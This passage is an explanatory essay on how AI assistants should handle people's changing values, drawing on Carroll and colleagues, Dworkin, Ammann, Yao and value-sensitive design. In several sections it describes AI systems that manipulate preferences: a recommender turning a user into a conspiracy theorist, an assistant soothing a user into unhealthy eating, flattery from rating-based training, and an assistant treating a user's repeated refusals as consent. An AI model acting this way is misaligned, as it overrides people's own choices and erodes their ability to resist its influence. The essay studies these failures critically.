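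The assistant can also defer the decision. If it holds the record until breakfast, the woman can still release it, and her family loses only a few hours. Deferring doesn't work when the delay could do harm. If the sensors have recorded no movement since noon, she may be lying on the floor, and waiting for her to answer could put her in more danger. She and the assistant need to agree beforehand whom it should alert when she doesn't respond.

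## Which changes should an agent follow?

Suppose the assistant in the flat asks the woman, and she says clearly that she used to put privacy first and now puts safety first. The assistant then knows that its old estimate is outdated, but not whether it should act on the new one.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. The assistant has both instructions and can tell which is newer, but it still has to decide which one to obey.

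Some changes cause no such difficulty. *1. Premise one* (Nora Ammann, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolates, and loses interest when she learns that it is empty. She still likes chocolate as much as before, so nobody would keep bringing her the box. The dispute is about changes that go beyond correcting a factual mistake.

### Follow what the person wants now

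The simplest rule is to act on the person's present priorities. The woman has to live with tonight's decision as she is now, not as she was in March. Any other rule also gives the assistant a reason to overrule her based on its own estimate of her values.

The usual objection to following people's present wishes is that they may come from tiredness, pressure or a passing mood. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore arbitrary ones. Their kidney study shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. The participants who answered repeated questions most consistently tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. An AI system should keep to their earlier, more careful answers if they were getting tired, but follow the later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Their choices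 are consistent with either explanation, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need people's reasons.

### Follow what the person endorses on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and wish she didn't. On this view, Alice's order for fast food has authority only if she would still endorse it after thinking it over.

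In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that an AI system's behaviour is acceptable only if the person's dissatisfaction in retrospect stays below a limit. They measure this dissatisfaction by how much she would rather her whole interaction with the system had gone differently, judged by the preferences she has at the end.

The weakness is that the system may have shaped those final preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of the story, Alice's assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of the outcome, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help. Kanwal and Tran recognise this danger and add other conditions, including protection against manipulation and a limit on how far a system may set someone's immediate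 wants against her longer-term values. They present their proposal as a sketch, and someone still has to choose the limits.

An agent could instead ask what Alice would want under ideal conditions. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster". Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can get into such a state and report back. An agent that followed this rule would have to act on its own guess about what a wiser Alice would want, and the real Alice could hardly correct it, because it could attribute her disagreement to a lack of wisdom. Asking her again tomorrow is a more modest test, although asking may itself change her answer.

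### Honour earlier commitments

Alice foresaw her later request and told the assistant to refuse it. Odysseus did much the same when he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. The argument for refusing Alice's request is that she authorised the refusal and her change of preference was predictable.

Economists and psychologists often explain such reversals by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which even a short delay makes a reward count for much less. In a simple version, a reward worth *V* that arrives in *D* days counts as *V*/(1 + *D*) today. Suppose fast food is worth 6 to Alice and feeling well the next day is worth 10.

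| When Alice considers it | Fast food | Feeling well the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Five days before the meal | 6/6 = 1.0 | 10/7 = 1.4 |
| One day before | 6/2 = 3.0 | 10/3 = 3.3 |
| When she orders | 6/1 = 6.0 | 10/2 = 5.0 |

Her preference reverses, but the 6 and the 10 stay the same throughout. By this account her values haven't changed, and the commitment protects the ranking she holds on every day except the day she has to choose.

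But the same commitment also binds Alice if she has really changed her mind, perhaps because her diagnosis was wrong or because she would now rather enjoy her food and accept the risk. One remedy is to let her cancel it at any time, with effect from the next day. With these figures, a day's notice is enough to make her prefer feeling well, so temptation alone wouldn't lead her to cancel. If she has changed her mind for good, the delay affects only one dinner. A day's notice won't help with a craving that lasts for weeks, and it would be dangerous in an emergency. If Alice had never made a commitment, an assistant that noticed her healthy habits would have no authority to enforce them.

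### Weigh past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a decision by someone whose values change as somewhat like a group decision. He proposes taking a weighted average of how the person's past, present and future selves value the options. People have considerable freedom in setting the weights, but past selves can have a claim on the present self, particularly if the present self benefits from sacrifices they made.

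Suppose the woman in the flat gave privacy a weight of 0.7 in March and gives it 0.4 now. With the scores used earlier for sharing and withholding the record, sharing is better if the weight is below about 0.46. If the assistant averages the two weights, with a share *s* for March and the rest for the present, the result is 0.4 + 0.3*s*, which rises above 0.46 once *s* is more than about a fifth. So sharing is better only if her March values count for less than about a fifth, and the assistant can't learn how much they should count from her choices about the record, however many it observes.

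The sum looks like the exponential average used in gradual forgetting, but gradual forgetting uses an evening in March only as evidence of what she wants today. Under Pettigrew's scheme, the assistant can give weight to what she wanted in March even when it knows exactly what she wants today.

This has some appeal for decisions that commit a person for years, since it explains why she should take account of interests she doesn't have yet. It is less convincing for an ordinary change of mind. A woman who has thought about privacy and concluded that she used to worry too much doesn't normally think her old worry should get a fifth of the weight in her decisions.

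Averaging also needs a common scale for the strength of different selves' preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe how, if each self reported its own ratings, the earlier self could exaggerate its objection until it outweighed the later self's approval. The later self could exaggerate in return, with no natural stopping point.

### Margo's advance directive

All these positions assume that the person can still reconsider. An *advance directive* is a document in which a person states how she wants to be treated if she can no longer decide for herself. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks whether such a document should be binding when the patient seems content with a life she once wanted to avoid.

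Dworkin's example is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease described by a medical student. She read mystery novels without keeping her place and painted the same picture over and over, and the student thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin then imagines that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

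Dworkin argues that respect for Margo means following her directive. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as pleasure and comfort, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a good one by her own standards. Painting serves Margo's experiential interests. Her directive expressed a conviction about how her life should go, and in his view that conviction still counts after she has forgotten it. He also argues from autonomy, which he understands as the capacity to shape one's life according to one's own character and beliefs. A competent person can use that capacity to replace an earlier decision with a new one. Margo has lost it, so her present contentment isn't a new decision and doesn't cancel the directive. Dworkin allows that there may be other good reasons to save her, but he thinks doing so would override her autonomy.

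In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that many people take things as they come rather than live by a plan for their life as a whole, so Dworkin's critical interests may not matter to them in the way he supposes. People who sign directives often know little about what dementia will be like for them, and someone in Margo's position can't revise her plans when she learns more, as other people can. The patient as she is now would also be the one to lose a life she enjoys. More radically, Dresser questions whether, after deep enough psychological change, the patient is still the same person who signed the directive, because if she isn't, one person is deciding about another's life.

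A defender of Dworkin can answer that people often make binding decisions in ignorance, such as when they write a will, and that ignoring directives would leave nobody any control over their last years. But a will disposes of property after its owner dies, while the directive would take away something Margo still has. The electric shock experiments also give some support to Dresser's point about ignorance, because what people said about imagined dilemmas was a poor guide to what they did in real ones.

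In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska questions how both sides describe the patient. She argues that many people with dementia can still value things, not merely want them, long after they lose the ability to plan a life around their values. If so, a patient's present wishes may express convictions as well as a desire for comfort.

Suppose the woman in the flat signed an instruction that her family must never see her record. Three years later she has dementia and asks for her daughter to see everything. An agent following Dworkin would ask whether she still has the capacity to make this kind of decision, and would keep to the instruction if she doesn't. If it followed Dresser, it would ask how she is now, for instance whether she is frightened when she is alone. Much less is at stake than in Margo's case, and the decision is easier to reverse, which favours following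 her present wishes.

Dworkin agrees that a competent woman can cancel what she said in March, so neither side's argument justifies an assistant in holding her to it. The assistant also shouldn't treat the change itself as a sign that she has lost her competence, because then she could never change her mind. Doctors and, if necessary, courts should judge her capacity, and she can name someone in advance to decide about her data if they find that she can't do so herself.

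### When the agent causes the change

Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of sequential decisions to agents that can change what people want. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the agent chooses an action *a* in state *s*. A transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state, and one fixed reward function scores each step. They add the person's *cognitive state* θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule now gives the joint probabilities of the next situation and the next cognitive state, and each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ. The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times.

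They define an agent as influencing a person if her cognitive state develops differently from how it would have if the agent had done nothing.

Two of their examples have the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Bob is an ordinary user, and a recommender system can show him conspiracy theory videos or not. The nudge makes Diana energetic, and the videos make Bob a conspiracy theorist. If the system stops, each goes back to how they were.

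| Who judges the step | The system does nothing | The system nudges Diana or shows Bob the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana, or Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Energetic Diana, or Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, a system that always acts and one that never does get these totals:

| Whose preferences count | Always act | Never act |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
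| The person's at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| The person's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

If the system judges each step by the person's preferences at that step, acting scores higher than not acting whenever there are at least three steps, because the early objection subtracts 100 once and the later approval adds 100 at every step. It would get Diana exercising, but it would also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the system judges every step by the preferences at the start, it would leave both of them alone. The numbers are identical in the two cases, so no rule based only on the numbers can treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues aren't certain that nudging Diana is right, because she may have good reason to want to be left alone. But anyone who wants the system to encourage her and spare Bob has to add a judgement that the model doesn't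 contain.

They compare eight rules and find a fault in each.

| Whose preferences count | Where the rule goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each step | It rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | It ignores every earlier objection, so even a single step is enough to justify converting Bob |
| The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
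| Those she would have had without the agent | It gives no credit for helping her to change for the better, and can still permit influence |
| The person's at each step, with influence forbidden | It often leaves the agent with nothing useful to do |
| The person's now, ignoring all later steps | It permits clickbait, because users lose trust only later |
| Those of one self that the designers choose | The designers may choose wrongly, and serving that self can still change the person |
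| Those of every self she could become | A single self that objects can block all help |

A rule based on starting preferences can still encourage influence, which is surprising because it gives the agent no credit for making anyone easier to please. Carroll and colleagues explain this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he will hate it. Judged by his original ambition, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, although he is miserable at every step. As in the worry about Margo, an earlier self's idea of a good life prevails over the later self's experience of it.

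Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the last rule in the table, is that a policy must do at least as well as inaction according to every self the person could become. Always nudging Diana fails because her tired self scores it at −1,000 and being left alone at 100. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, but reply that if no action an agent could take is clearly good for every self, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it.

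Existing systems already roughly follow some of these rules. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time counts the user's preferences at each step. Language models trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closer to counting preferences at the end, which may be one reason why they flatter users. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions. The model behind these rules also assumes that the agent knows every reward function a person could have and how she moves between them. No real agent knows this, but the assumption strengthens the argument because even an agent with this knowledge would still face the conflict.

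### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Ammann gives a reason to think it would be a mistake for an agent to try to avoid the problem by never influencing anyone's values. People have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never considered, so they have to form new values as they go. They may *replace* a value, as when a meat-eater comes to believe that animals matter morally. They may *develop* one, by coming to care about compassion as well as courage. Or they may *refine* one, by deciding that honesty rules out misleading people as well as lying to them. Some people also pursue values they can't fully appreciate yet, as when someone listens to difficult music because she hopes to come to love it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this *aspiration*. An agent that held such a person to her present tastes would be working against her.

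In the next essay of the same series, Ammann argues that whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about. Her criterion is self-determination. Roughly, a change is legitimate to the extent that the person takes an active part in it and stays able to question it, resist it and change course again. It is illegitimate if it bypasses or weakens that ability.

This adds something missing from the examples of Diana and Bob. Diana's change is probably legitimate if she signed up for the nudges, knows what they are for and can switch them off. Bob's probably isn't if he doesn't know why he is seeing the videos and they teach him to distrust everyone who might disagree. The numbers can be the same in both cases because they measure only how much each self likes the result.

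The criterion is hard to apply because self-determination comes in degrees. Parents, friends and advertisers influence people without asking, and few people could say how they got most of their values. Some experiences, such as having a child, also change people in ways they can't foresee, so they can't give fully informed consent beforehand. But an agent can check whether it told the person what it was doing, whether she could easily have stopped it, and whether she still hears from people who disagree. If any of these is false, the agent shouldn't count her new preference as support for what it did.

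### When refusal counts as consent

A milder kind of influence can build up in ordinary conversation. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes an illustrative scene in which a user has made a serious mistake at work and owes their manager a report by morning. At midnight, the user tells the assistant that they are tired and don't want to write it. The assistant knows from earlier conversations how much they fear losing the job, so it sympathises and keeps suggesting easier ways to finish. After several refusals, it points out that the user could have closed the window but is "still here, talking with me", and the user gives in.

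Yao distinguishes what a user writes from what the system infers from the context. These inferences shape the system's replies, which stay in the context and influence later inferences, so the user's latest message has less and less effect. Eventually the system interprets the user's refusals as a need for an easier way to write the report, and the continued conversation as a sign that the user wants to write it. Yao calls this *intention override*.

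The inference is bad even on statistical grounds. People who secretly want encouragement keep talking, but so do people who are annoyed and want the assistant to stop. If both groups stay in the conversation nine times out of ten, a user's staying is no evidence of which group they belong to.

At the end of Yao's scene, the user finishes the report in half an hour, feels proud and thanks the assistant. Judged by the user's preferences at that point, the assistant did well. But Ammann's criterion makes it easier to see what went wrong, because the user's refusals had stopped affecting what happened.

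Yao predicts that this drift can slow down but never reverse unless someone clears the context or ends the conversation, but says that nobody has tested the framework in controlled experiments. The claim that systems behave this way to keep users talking is also an assumption, and it may not be true of every assistant. The suggested remedies, ending the conversation and comparing the answers of several systems, don't suit a home-care assistant very well because it goes on acting after the conversation stops. It could follow a stricter rule, under which a refusal stands until the woman raises the matter again herself, except in emergencies that she has agreed on beforehand.

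### Designing for value change

Designers can't decide in advance which future changes a system should follow, but they can make sure it is able to follow them. *Design for value change* (van de Poel, 2018) proposed a classification of value changes and several technical features for coping with them. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), which van de Poel co-wrote, develops the idea.

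They list five kinds of change. A new value can emerge, as sustainability did. A familiar value can become relevant to a technology, as health did when people living near wind turbines complained about the noise. Priorities can change, as when car designers began to give more weight to pedestrian safety. The meaning of a value can shift, as when people came to think of privacy mainly in terms of data. Or the value can stay the same while the requirements that follow from it change, as when the European Union banned battery cages for hens. A system that can only adjust the weights it gives to values can handle a change in priorities, but not the other four kinds of change.

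Van der Weij and colleagues recommend three strategies for unforeseen changes. One is to make a design *adaptable*, so that it can itself be altered. In the flat, this would let the woman add independence to the assistant's list of values. Another is to make a design *flexible in use*, so that it can be used in different ways without being altered, like a thermostat that people can also set by hand. The hallway panel already provides this flexibility, since she can reverse any decision there.

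A design has *value robustness* if it is still good enough when people rank or understand the values differently. Van der Weij and colleagues suggest choosing the option with the best average score across several possible sets of values. As an invented example, suppose a short daily summary scores 0.7 for both privacy and safety, and the other scores are as before.

| Weight on privacy | Full record | Short summary | Nothing |
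|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The summary is the best default here because it has the highest average score, although it comes second with two of the three weights. But an option with the best average can still fail badly with one set of values. For example, an option that scored 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30 would have a higher average than the summary. Designers who care about the worst case should check it separately.

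Van der Weij and colleagues argue that designers should also keep looking for value changes after a product is in use, and redesign it if necessary. Their examples mostly concern whole societies, and they mean values that moral reasons support, so they aren't proposing that designers follow every change in public taste. They also don't say who should have the authority to change one person's settings. If anyone in the hallway can adapt the assistant, the daughter can adapt it to her own priorities. Even the user's own access may need a limit if she has asked for one. Alice, for example, would be best served by a setting she can change for tomorrow but not for tonight.
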